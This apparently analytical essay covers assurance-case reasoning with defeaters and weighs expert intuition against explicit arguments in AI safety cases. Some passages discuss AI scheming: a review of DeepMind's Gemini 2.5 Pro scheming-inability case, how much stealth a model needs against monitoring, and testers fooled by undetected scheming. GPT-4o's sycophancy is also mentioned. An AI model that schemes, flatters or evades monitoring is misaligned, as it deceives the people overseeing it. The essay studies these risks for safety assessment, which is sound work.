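The software assumes that every reasoning step is sound until someone objects. Bloomfield and colleagues preferred defeaters to having assessors tick a box beside each step they accept, because a defeater can record why someone disagrees. But an uneasy reviewer who says nothing looks the same in the diagram as one who approves every step, which is a good reason to let people enter a doubt before they can explain it.

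Most defeaters are exploratory: they call a node into question without claiming to be its opposite. An exact defeater is the strict negation of a claim that has no supporting argument of its own, so settling the defeater also settles the claim. The results of an investigation therefore differ:

| Result of the investigation | Claim under an exploratory defeater | Claim under an exact defeater |
|---|---|---|
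| Not started or not finished | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Defeater sustained | Unsupported | False |
| Defeater refuted | Judged as if nobody had objected | True |

A sustained exploratory defeater leaves the claim unsupported rather than false because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion.

### An example with a light bulb

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the rules with an electrician who has just installed a light. The electrician argues that the light is OK because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all OK, and adds a side-claim that nothing else needs checking. All of these claims have support, so the top claim, that the light is OK, counts as true.

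A reviewer then doubts the side-claim, suspecting that the electrician has overlooked something. The side-claim and the top claim immediately become unsupported, although nobody disputes that the bulb, switch and wiring are fine. After some thought, the reviewer realizes that the checks show only that the light works today, and that it would be of little use if it failed next week. The doubt is now an exploratory defeater supported by an argument that the bulb might soon wear out or the switch or wiring might fail, any one of which would be enough.

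The electrician can answer with a second-level defeater, which targets another defeater or part of the argument for it. The electrician challenges the reviewer's claim, "The bulb is OK now but will soon wear out", with "The bulb has a long life". This defeater is exact because the team treats each statement as the negation of the other. The bulb turns out to be an LED, so it has a long life and the reviewer's claim is false.

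The top claim is still unsupported, because nobody has looked into how long the switch and wiring will last, and either could still prove the reviewer right. Bloomfield and colleagues would now extend the main argument to cover the future as well as the present, and mark the reviewer's defeater as addressed. They add that a real team would skip most of this and revise the argument as soon as everyone agreed that future failures matter.

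A second-level defeater, which is an objection to an objection, has to bring in something new. If the reviewer says "You have overlooked something" and the electrician replies "No, I haven't", the reply adds nothing to the original argument. A second-level defeater should usually target a particular claim in the argument for the objection, and a vague doubt has no such argument. The electrician had no reason to mention the LED until the reviewer mentioned the bulb. Developers who want to refute a vague doubt rather than dismiss it therefore have a reason to help the dissenter make it precise.

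At OpenAI, a tester could have turned "it feels slightly off" into an objection to the unwritten assumption that the company's checks would reveal any serious fault in the GPT-4o update. Investigators could have upheld that objection without first working out what was wrong with the model. They only needed to think of one serious fault that the checks would all miss, and staff had already been discussing sycophancy.

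### Defeasible reasoning and eliminative argumentation

*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) traces the idea of a defeater to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who argued in 1958 that formal logic misrepresents how people reason in practice. One of Toulmin's examples, slightly adapted, is "Harry was born in Bermuda, so Harry is a British citizen". The evidence supports the conclusion only through the general rule that people born in Bermuda are British citizens. Toulmin called such a rule a warrant. This one has exceptions, so a careful speaker would say that Harry is "presumably" British.

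The philosopher John Pollock developed the idea and distinguished rebutting defeaters from undercutting ones. Evidence that Harry had renounced his citizenship would rebut the conclusion, while evidence that both his parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda would undercut the inference. Goodenough and colleagues credit Prakken with pointing out undermining defeaters, such as the discovery that Harry was born in London, not Bermuda.

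Philosophers call this kind of reasoning defeasible. Goodenough and colleagues write its general form as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", and they stress the dots because nobody ever knows the full list of exceptions. A person with an intuitive dissent suspects there is another exception but cannot yet name it.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, take the word "defeater" from work on defeasible reasoning, but little else. Logics of defeasible reasoning work out what to believe while the available information is incomplete or contradictory. An emergency room doctor has to reason in a similar way, since treatment cannot wait for every test result. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to resolve the contradictions before anyone relies on the safety case. They say a finished case should be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information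 would change the decision.

Goodenough and colleagues combined defeaters with Francis Bacon's 1620 proposal that investigators could establish a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. In their method, eliminative argumentation, engineers list reasons for doubting a claim and remove them one at a time. If they have eliminated i of n defeaters, their confidence is "i out of n". The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen called this a Baconian probability, but it differs from an ordinary probability. A score of 0 out of 4 means that nobody has removed any doubts yet, and the claim may well be true. A score of 2 out of 4 is also different from 1 out of 2, because it leaves two doubts instead of one.

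The main example is a program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error that would show up every time the block runs. One test runs three of the blocks without failing, which removes three of the four ways the claim could be directly false. A proof that the reasoning step is valid removes the only undercutting doubt. The doubt about the fourth block remains, as do three about the evidence: the method for judging the test's success may be wrong, the results may belong to another version of the program, and the record of which blocks ran may be mistaken. Four of the eight doubts have been removed, so the score is 4 out of 8.

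Ordinary probability gives a different result. If each block has a one in a thousand chance of containing such an error, the probability that the program has none is 99.6% before any testing and 99.9% after the test. Goodenough and colleagues find their count more informative because it shows what the test accomplished. That is fair, but someone deciding whether to use the program would still want to know the 99.9% figure.

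The count also depends on how the engineers divide the argument. The program has only two routes through it, so if they had argued route by route, the same test would have removed one of two direct doubts instead of three of four. For this reason, Goodenough and colleagues warn readers not to compare scores between arguments. They also acknowledge that a simple count ignores how likely or important each doubt is. A team could raise its score from 4 out of 8 to 14 out of 18 by listing ten trivial doubts and removing them all. An unexplained dissent would lower the original score to 4 out of 9, and no test could remove it until someone worked out what it was about.

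Bloomfield and colleagues prefer a positive argument that a system is safe. But their diagrams also let a team attach the exact defeater "The system is unsafe" to the top claim and then refute every reason for believing it. They note that engineers have successfully used this approach, called eliminative argumentation, on real systems, and one report they cite concerns the machine protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In classical logic, showing that a system is not unsafe is the same as showing that it is safe. The eliminative version has the practical advantage of making people look for trouble, which counters confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes.

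Both versions depend on a list that may be incomplete. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that a team arguing from a list of hazards is really saying that it knows of no circumstances in which the system is unsafe. Vague doubts are often about whether the list is complete, and a long record of eliminated defeaters does not resolve them.

It is also unclear how confident people should be after refuting a doubt. In eliminative argumentation, each refutation counts as progress. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether it should raise confidence in the case or only restore it to where it was before anyone objected. The answer plausibly depends on how thorough the investigation was. Finding no flaw should raise confidence if the investigators would probably have found one had it existed.

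### Whether one doubt can block any case

If any doubt makes the top claim unsupported, a single reviewer could apparently stop any release by writing "something is wrong here" and refusing to elaborate. Bloomfield and colleagues apply the rule even to doubts that nobody has developed, writing that "the mere existence of the doubt calls the affected claim into question".

Bloomfield and Rushby leave room for human judgment. A person, not the software, decides whether a defeater affects the node it points to, and the investigators can dismiss a doubt they find unwarranted. This works well for specific objections. For example, a complaint about a drone's color clearly has no bearing on whether it can fly in high wind. It works less well for unexplained doubts, because a doubt that something is wrong with a step is relevant to that step by definition. The people judging relevance may also be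 the developers, who would like the doubt to be irrelevant. If evaluators and developers cannot agree about a defeater, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that each side build its own argument about it, but a dissenter without reasons cannot do that.

Another way to remove the block is to accept the doubt as a residual risk. Bloomfield and Rushby sort such risks into three grades. A significant risk is above the threshold for concern on its own, so the developers must eliminate or reduce it. A minor risk is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it, so the developers have to manage how many there are: "10 might be acceptable, but not 100". A negligible risk is so small that even many together stay below the threshold.

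Some doubts may not be residual. Bloomfield and Rushby accept a small, acknowledged gap in the reasoning, such as the possibility that a system designed to survive two faults will suffer three. But they require the team to investigate and eliminate any suspicion that a reasoning step is wrong, because the consequences could be serious. This is a good reason to ask a dissenter early on whether they feel that something is missing or that something is mistaken.

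Grading a risk also requires some idea of how likely and how harmful it is, and an unexplained doubt provides neither. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest relying on experts' best efforts, and say the experts need only establish that the risk is well below the threshold. Even that may not be possible with advanced AI. Barrett and colleagues examined a safety case in which the developer could not test for novel kinds of cyberattack, since nobody knew what they would be, and relied on monitoring to catch them after release. Assessing any remaining doubt about the monitoring then requires assessing the risk from those same unknown attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, the ability to withstand surprises, but do not work out how.

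A team can also abuse the label "residual risk" by applying it to every awkward doubt. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, warn that safety cases for frontier AI could become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the system. A list of accepted risks that doesn't explain why they were accepted would be a good example.

For teams with more doubts than time, Barrett and colleagues propose an order of work. Defeaters that threaten the logic of the argument, such as those aimed at reasoning steps, come before all others. Next come those that would force the widest changes if they were true, because such changes can make other work useless. The team gives each remaining defeater a score:

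*score = (probability that the defeater is true + impact) ÷ effort needed to settle it*

All three quantities run from 0 to 1, and the team can weight them differently. Impact means how much a refutation would raise confidence in the top claim. Invented values for two defeaters from the worked example show how the scoring works. The defeater that novel cyberattacks may go unnoticed for weeks scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6, or 1.38. The defeater that managers under pressure to keep the system online may not follow the shutdown procedure scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8, or 0.85, so the team should look into unnoticed attacks first.

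Because the score adds probability to impact, a doubt that is 90% likely to be true but makes no difference would score 1.5 at an effort of 0.6 and outrank both of these. Multiplying them, as in the usual definition of risk, would avoid this problem. Barrett and colleagues notice that the impact values in their example are about ten times smaller than the probabilities, and they advise teams to check how much the choice of weights changes the ranking.

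The probabilities are also hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues asked 50 instances of a small language model, GPT-4o mini, to estimate how likely each of eight defeaters in the cyberattack case was to hold. Seven of the estimates fell between 62% and 73%, a range too narrow to distinguish much between those defeaters.

The case stays incomplete until the team has dismissed or accepted every defeater, so ranking them does not stop a vague doubt from blocking it. But ranking can still help the dissenter get the doubt examined early. Nobody can estimate the effort needed to settle a doubt without knowing what it is about, but if the dissenter can say that it concerns a reasoning step, it goes to the front of the queue without a score.

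The objection is therefore right about how one doubt affects the diagram, but it overstates the dissenter's power. A team can still dismiss a doubt, and the rules mainly require it to write down why. Under pressure to release, the team seems more likely to write down a weak reason than to be blocked permanently. It could guard against this by agreeing in advance how much time to spend on an unexplained doubt, with more for doubts about important steps and for dissenters with good track records. Whether to release the system if the time runs out is a separate decision.

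### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addressed scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most capable humans. It used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

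In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) applied Assurance 2.0 to this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, roughly four person-months. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the intended top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft. Bloomfield helped create Assurance 2.0, and Barrett was first author of the earlier work on ranking defeaters, so the review is a demonstration of the method by people who believe in it.

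The premise about stealth depended on the claim that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. If so, a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. DeepMind labeled its support for this claim "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled from sabotaging or taking over a company. They concluded that it was closer to "an intuitive analogy" than to a claim DeepMind had backed with evidence.

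So a formal argument with published tests depended at a crucial point on someone's intuition about what was plausible. A dissenter who distrusted that premise but couldn't say why would also have been relying on intuition, but only the premise would have looked like part of an argument, because it was in the diagram.

The reviewers also looked for counterexamples and chose two accidents in which a faulty software change caused large losses although nobody was hiding anything. CrowdStrike's July 2024 update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. An error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 cost more than $460 million. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers set their own threshold, which was $1 billion for financial loss. The Knight Capital loss is below that, but the CrowdStrike case is enough to cast doubt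 on the claim.

The reviewers judged that the test results moderately supported narrow claims about how the model behaved on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. DeepMind had identified several defeaters itself, but said its conclusion would hold for the near future anyway, without estimating the risks or explaining why they were acceptable. The reviewers held the case to the standard for a release decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. They thought the gaps reflected the state of the field more than any failing specific to DeepMind.

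An appendix describes how each reviewer read the safety case alone and wrote down their doubts before any structured analysis. Their combined lists already included many of the problems that the team later worked out in detail. All the reviewers could also tell at this stage that the case was incomplete. Those with more experience of AI, AI testing and safety assurance spotted more of the problems immediately.

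This suggests that an expert's first impression can contain much of what months of analysis will find, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. The reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so they knew what kinds of fault to look for, and they were trying to show that the system was unsafe to deploy. Their early doubts may also have shaped the later work, since they recommend that a team leader use the first readings to decide who investigates what. The link with experience is based on six people, and the reviewers give no figures for it. They also don't say how many early doubts turned out to be unfounded, which we would need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio for such doubts.

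At the end of the project, the reviewers went back to their first lists and found four significant points that they had not pursued:

- DeepMind had considered whether the model could scheme, but not how inclined it was to do so.
- It had treated the ability to scheme as all or nothing, when a model might have it in part.
- The amount of stealth a model needs depends on how good the monitoring is.
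- DeepMind described its case as an argument that the model lacked a dangerous ability, but parts of it were about human control over the model.

All four points are clear enough to investigate, so vagueness was not the problem. The reviewers say they might have developed them further with more time. In principle, Assurance 2.0 prevents such omissions, because a doubt on the diagram keeps the case open until someone deals with it, but the reviewers found these by rereading a list. That precaution would take any team little effort.

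### Finding the words for an objection

Barrett and colleagues recommend a "pre-mortem", in which people imagine that the safety case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. This may help a dissenter who is stuck, because they can describe what went wrong instead of criticizing a particular step.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a more systematic aid from the study of argumentation. Researchers have catalogued common kinds of argument and listed critical questions that expose the usual weaknesses of each. An argument from expert opinion has six, including how credible the expert is. Dissenters who cannot say what is wrong with a step can go through the questions for that kind of argument and see whether one matches their doubt.

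Language models can also suggest objections. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) presents tests that a group led from the University of Toronto ran with engineers from industry. The running example is adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. Viger contrasts two objections to its safety case. The first is that some unconsidered factor might undermine one of the claims, which is no more informative than "I think there is something wrong here". The second is that the case does not account for incorrect sensor readings, and that this omission could undermine a particular claim by leaving the testing goals incomplete. An engineer can learn from this objection what the problem is, where it is and why it matters.

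Three reviewers assessed 171 model-generated defeaters. About 52% gave concrete information on all three points, and only about 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing safety cases and included about 32% of its defeaters in those cases. They found it especially useful as a check after their own first pass. About 23% of the defeaters in that study came only from people, and about 30% came only from the model.

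These figures show that engineers found many of the objections worth recording, but not that the objections exposed real flaws. A better test would be to plant known faults in safety cases and count how many a model finds. The results date from May 2025 or earlier and probably understate what current models can do, because language models have improved a great deal since then.

Viger argues that the risk is acceptable because a model's mistakes in this role create false doubt rather than false confidence, and engineers review each suggestion. That is mostly right, although false doubts take time to investigate. A team could also become overconfident if it assumed a long list of generated objections was complete.

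An intuitive dissenter may get the most from a model by asking it for twenty specific objections to the step they distrust, because recognizing the right objection is often easier than thinking of it. Viger's studies did not test this. The obvious danger is that a dissenter under pressure to explain themselves may seize on a plausible objection unrelated to what was bothering them. The developers will refute it and consider the matter closed. After any refutation, it is therefore worth asking the dissenter whether the original doubt has gone. If it hasn't, the team has refuted the wrong objection, and the doubt should stay on the diagram.

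## When expert judgment beats a model

Some dissenters will still be unable to explain a doubt after studying a map, working through critical questions and reading twenty suggested objections. The reviewer must then weigh a person's judgment against an explicit argument. Researchers have compared expert judgment with explicit rules since the 1920s, and the experts have usually done worse than the rules or only as well. This record seems to favor the argument, but it comes from problems very unlike AI risk. It also contains good evidence about which experts are worth listening to.

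### What Meehl compared

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of making predictions. Statistical prediction applies a fixed rule, such as an equation or a table of past results, to the facts of a case. In expert prediction, which Meehl called "clinical", someone thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, and reaches a conclusion. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) stresses that the two methods differ in how they combine facts, and that either can use any kind of fact. For example, a formula can include a psychiatrist's impression that a patient is withdrawn, and a psychiatrist can interpret a precise test score by intuition.

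Some of the winning rules were very crude. In a 1928 study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, the sociologist Ernest Burgess simply counted how many of 21 factors were in each person's favor. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided. In a 1943 study, counselors predicted new college students' grades after interviewing them and reading their thick files. An equation with only two inputs, the student's high school record and an aptitude test score, matched the counselors for female students and beat them for male ones.

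Meehl found about 20 such comparisons, and Grove and Meehl later judged that the experts had won none of them. Grove and colleagues then collected 136 studies about health and human behavior, and published their full analysis in 2000. They counted a study as a win for one side only if the gap was large enough to matter, such as 60% correct against 50%. In the final count, as given in Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the statistical method won 63 studies (46%), the experts won 8 (6%), and the other 65 (48%) were roughly even. Grove had hoped to identify areas where experts excel, but the eight studies the experts won had nothing obvious in common. The experts' training and experience also made little difference to the results.

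A 2006 review by Ægisdóttir and colleagues compared mental health practitioners' predictions with statistical ones. They drew 92 effect sizes, or measures of the gap in accuracy between the two methods, from 67 studies. Among the 48 effect sizes that met their strictest standards, using statistics increased accuracy by 13%. Of those 48, 52% favored the statistical method, 38% showed similar accuracy and 10% favored the experts, according to Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*.

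Draws were therefore common, but they overstate the experts' skill, because the experts had more information than the rule in most of Grove's studies and never had less. However, Grove and colleagues left out comparisons in which experts could decline to judge the hard cases. That was fair, since the rules had to judge every case, but it makes their result weak evidence about someone who usually stays quiet and objects only now and then.

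### Inconsistency, and whether the contest was fair

Kahneman and Klein consider inconsistency a major weakness of informal judgment, because people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. The best demonstration is a 1970 study in which Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. The profiles came from 861 patients whom others had diagnosed independently. Goldberg fitted an equation to predict each clinician's judgments, then tested the equations on new cases. They were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each equation did better because it applied the clinician's usual policy the same way every time, even though it contained no knowledge that the clinician lacked.

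Recht argues that the contest favored the rules almost by definition. Suppose we group together everyone with the same recorded facts, and a fraction *q* of the group turns out to reoffend. A forecaster who has only those facts must give everyone in the group the same probability, *p*. A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and what happened (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). The group's average score is

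*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

The best score is the lowest, and it comes from setting the prediction *p* equal to the observed rate *q*. If 70% of the group reoffend, for example, predicting 0.7 for everyone scores 0.21, while predicting 0.9 scores 0.25. So if the future resembles the past, the best possible forecast comes from counting past cases. Recht calls this "metrical determinism" because once people agree to grade predictions by their average score, they have effectively chosen which method wins. He objects that someone affected by a decision cares more about their own case than about the average, and that judges and doctors often consider benefits that the score leaves out.

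The proof correctly shows that the best possible rule predicts at least as well as anyone working from the same facts, but it explains less than Recht suggests. An equation with two inputs did as well as counselors who had interviewed the students, and the counselors' inconsistency explains that better than the proof does. Grove and Meehl had also answered the complaint that averages are irrelevant to a unique case. They imagine a prisoner whom a dictator forces to play Russian roulette once, with a choice between a revolver with one live round and one with five. No prisoner would ignore the odds just because he will pull the trigger only once.

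Other criticisms concern how widely the finding applies. Recht points out that Meehl's comparison needs a short list of possible outcomes and machine-readable facts, and that rules become less accurate as the population changes. In medicine, a *Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules with Clinical Judgment* (2015) found that the rules were rarely better than doctors' judgment. The two probably differed because they used different thresholds for treating a patient as ill, so one missed fewer diagnoses and the other cleared more people. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004), an online notebook since revised several times, raises the possibility that the experiments do not reproduce the conditions in which experts normally work. Its author has trouble reconciling the experiments with research in which people judge familiar kinds of problem very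 well using simple rules of thumb.

These are good reasons not to apply Meehl's finding too broadly. But none of the critics has found a large class of the questions Meehl studied, with fixed facts and a simple outcome, on which experts reliably do better than a model.

### Broken legs and too many exceptions

Meehl accepted that an expert may know something decisive that a rule leaves out. In his best-known example, which Recht retells, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows that should lower the probability to nearly zero. Recht's proof does not apply here, because the expert and the rule are not working from the same facts.

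Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that experts who are free to override a rule find too many exceptions, and so make more bad corrections than good ones. *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* likewise reports that rules outperform even experts who can see the rule's answer, apparently because the experts give their own judgment too much weight.

Simple arithmetic shows why overriding a rule is risky. Suppose a rule correctly answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. An expert who reverses 20 of its answers at random will on average spoil 16 correct ones and fix four wrong ones, leaving 68 correct. To break even, the expert must fix ten, half of the rule's mistakes. If the rule gets 95 right, an expert who makes 20 reversals cannot break even, because the rule made only five mistakes. An expert who makes two reversals, each because of something as decisive as a broken leg, will probably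 improve on either rule.

### What happened when people overrode a rule

Economists and forecasting researchers have since studied overrides in ordinary workplaces, where the people making them had real responsibility for the results.

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2017) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job similar to data entry or call-center work. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could still hire anyone they liked. Workers stayed about 25% longer once a firm began using the test, which mattered to these firms because half of their workers left within 99 days.

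The researchers then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. The managers who made the most exceptions had workers who left sooner, which is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions mainly because they knew something the test missed. At the firms that measured hourly output, making more exceptions was not associated with higher output either. Carrier Management (2015) reports a more direct comparison from the same research. When managers chose a yellow applicant over greens and hired those greens later, the greens stayed about 8% longer.

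One weakness is that the researchers could not see job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been cases in which every green applicant had turned the job down. They tried to allow for this by controlling for location and local labor markets. The 25% gain came while managers were free to ignore the test. Managers who had the test did better than those without it, but they would probably have done better still if they had overruled it less.

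Bail decisions are a harder test, because an override can release a dangerous person or keep a harmless one in jail. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm there estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime before trial, and recommends release or detention. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

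Those overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues estimated this from the court's nearly random assignment of defendants to judges. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same overall release rate, so that a judge did not look unskilled merely for being lenient. Overrides raised the misconduct rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random.

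The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They were similar to the others in years of experience, demographics and politics, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They also used the recorded facts in much the same way, so the difference apparently lay in how they used information the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on a defendant's mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. An AI reviewer could easily make the same mistake after reading about an alarming incident at another company.

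Business forecasters override their models even more often. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007) examined more than 60,000 demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, where planners had adjusted 75% of the statistical forecasts. The planners usually thought they had good reasons and were too confident that their changes would help. Large adjustments tended to improve accuracy, but small ones made no material difference and sometimes reduced accuracy. Downward adjustments were more likely to help than upward ones. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, found that upward adjustments also went in the wrong direction more often, which suggests a general bias toward optimism.

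The difference between large and small adjustments probably comes from the reasons behind them. *Forecasting in supply chain companies* (2011) reports that the large adjustments that improved accuracy were ones planners had made for important reasons. A planner who knows that a big customer has just canceled an order has information the model lacks, while a planner who takes 2% off a forecast may only be tinkering. The direction of an adjustment matters because people readily believe good news about their own sales. A correction the forecaster would rather not make is more credible, for the same reason that misgivings about an AI system are more informative when they come from someone who wants it released.

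Research on doctors is mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and others, who found that most departures from the treatment guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. But they also cite Finkelstein and others (2022), who found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more. In a 2023 study by Agarwal and others, giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions did not make them more accurate on average unless they also received contextual information about the patient. Combining a person and a machine therefore improves decisions only if the person contributes something the machine lacks and knows when to leave its answer alone.

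### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career demonstrating errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions were often excellent. They wrote their 2009 article to find out where they disagreed, and discovered that they mostly didn't. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, in which something about a situation prompts an expert to remember what it meant before. If so, intuition can be skilled only under two conditions:

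- The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues to what will happen.
- The person must have had the chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus since the 1990s that decision-making expertise exists but emerges only under conditions researchers can specify.

Nurses who care for premature and sick newborns meet both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could recognize that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers identified the signs they were using by questioning them closely about particular babies. Some of these signs had never appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A doctor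 would have been wise to listen to an intuitive dissenter among these nurses who distrusted a reassuring blood test.

Picking individual stocks fails the first condition. If public information could reliably predict a share's future price, traders would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it. Long-term political forecasting is similar. Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts predicted distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein blame the task rather than the experts, because history is too complicated to forecast that far ahead.

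Experience can make intuition worse if the feedback is misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and each new case seemed to confirm his intuition.

How sure someone feels is little help in deciding whether to trust them. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt strongly that he could tell how each would turn out. Figures from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. Confidence often depends on how well the available information fits together, and weak, repetitive evidence can fit together very well. This should worry someone who makes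 a tidy argument as much as someone who doubts that argument.

Skill is also narrower than people expect. Auditors may be very good with hard figures, such as what customers owe a company, but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A financial analyst may be able to judge whether a business will do well, but not whether its shares are underpriced. Each pair of tasks uses much of the same knowledge, so neither the expert nor anyone else can easily see where the expert's skill ends.

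### What carries over to arguments about AI risk

A structured argument about AI risk is not a statistical rule, so Meehl's comparisons of such rules with experts don't show that the argument should usually prevail over a dissenter's intuition. Kahneman and Klein list what people need to build a statistical rule: confidence that they have the right variables, an outcome they can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify the effort, and circumstances that are unlikely to change soon. An argument that advanced AI will cause a catastrophe fails at least three of these requirements. For example, there is no set of past cases in which some civilizations built such systems and survived while others did not. Carlsmith's 40% for the premise that alignment is difficult is therefore not an observed frequency.

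Some of the rules that beat experts also used judgments as inputs, so the problem is not simply that the inputs are judgments. A 1941 scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy had 30 items, some as impressionistic as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Its weights were also chosen by judgment. It correctly predicted 90% of the complete remissions, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff. Dawes's *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* discusses a class of such "improper" models, whose weights are not fitted to the data. Grove and Meehl cite evidence that even equal or randomly scrambled weights can work remarkably well.

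People can sometimes build a good rule without outcome data, but they need outcome data to find out that it is good. Researchers learned to trust these rules by comparing their predictions with what happened. An argument such as Carlsmith's is untested, as the electroshock scale was before anyone had tried it on a patient. Grove and Meehl more or less concede the point. When clinicians object that no formula exists for their problem, Grove and Meehl reply that "one cannot use something one does not have", so the debate is irrelevant to those clinicians. The record in favor of models therefore does not settle a conflict between a dissenter and an argument about AI catastrophe.

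This doesn't help the dissenter much, because the conditions for skilled intuition are just as far from being met. Nobody has had feedback on whether advanced AI causes catastrophes, and the closest task that Kahneman and Klein discuss is long-term political forecasting, where experts did poorly. (People's record at forecasting AI is separate evidence.) A brilliant AI engineer knows how to build systems but, like the financial analyst, may have no special ability to foresee their effects on the world.

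People relying on untrained intuition may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked. Kahneman and Klein describe how people told that a student read fluently at age four tend to guess an equally impressive college grade average, although early reading is a weak guide to grades. Similarly, someone who finds an AI catastrophe absurd may be judging how much it sounds like science fiction, and someone who finds it almost certain may be judging how vividly they can picture it.

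Intuition is more likely to be reliable in safety cases for existing models. A tester who has spent years with successive versions of a model has seen many examples and often learns within days how users react, so both conditions may hold for qualities such as tone and reliability. The GPT-4o testers were judging qualities of this kind. The conditions hold much less well for rare or hidden behavior. If a model schemed without being caught, its testers would see nothing wrong and take that as evidence of their good judgment. Reviewers should therefore trust a tester more on some claims in a safety case than on others.

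The finding about inconsistency probably carries over, since it concerns how people judge, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's estimate varied with his mood. A map solves part of this problem, because multiplying the same six numbers always gives the same answer, but the numbers themselves are still noisy. Goldberg's equations removed much of the noise because he fitted each one to many of a clinician's judgments, while a single set of six ratings keeps all the noise from the day it was made. Both the author and the dissenter could rate the premises several times, some weeks apart and without looking at their earlier answers, and use the averages. If the dissent is strong in one session and absent in the next, it should carry little weight. Averaging cannot fix a consistent mistake, though, such as always overrating the same premise.

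It is less certain how the override studies apply to AI risk. Managers and judges found too many exceptions to rules that worked, but nobody knows whether multiplying six probabilities about AI works. Someone who rejects the result is not overriding a rule with a proven record, so the usual presumption against exceptions doesn't apply. A more plausible lesson is that successful overrides tended to rest on relevant information the model lacked or on an important reason for a large change. In business forecasting, they also more often went against the forecaster's hopes. No one appears to have tested whether the same features distinguish good dissents from AI safety cases, but a reviewer could start by looking for them.

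### Questions for the dissenter

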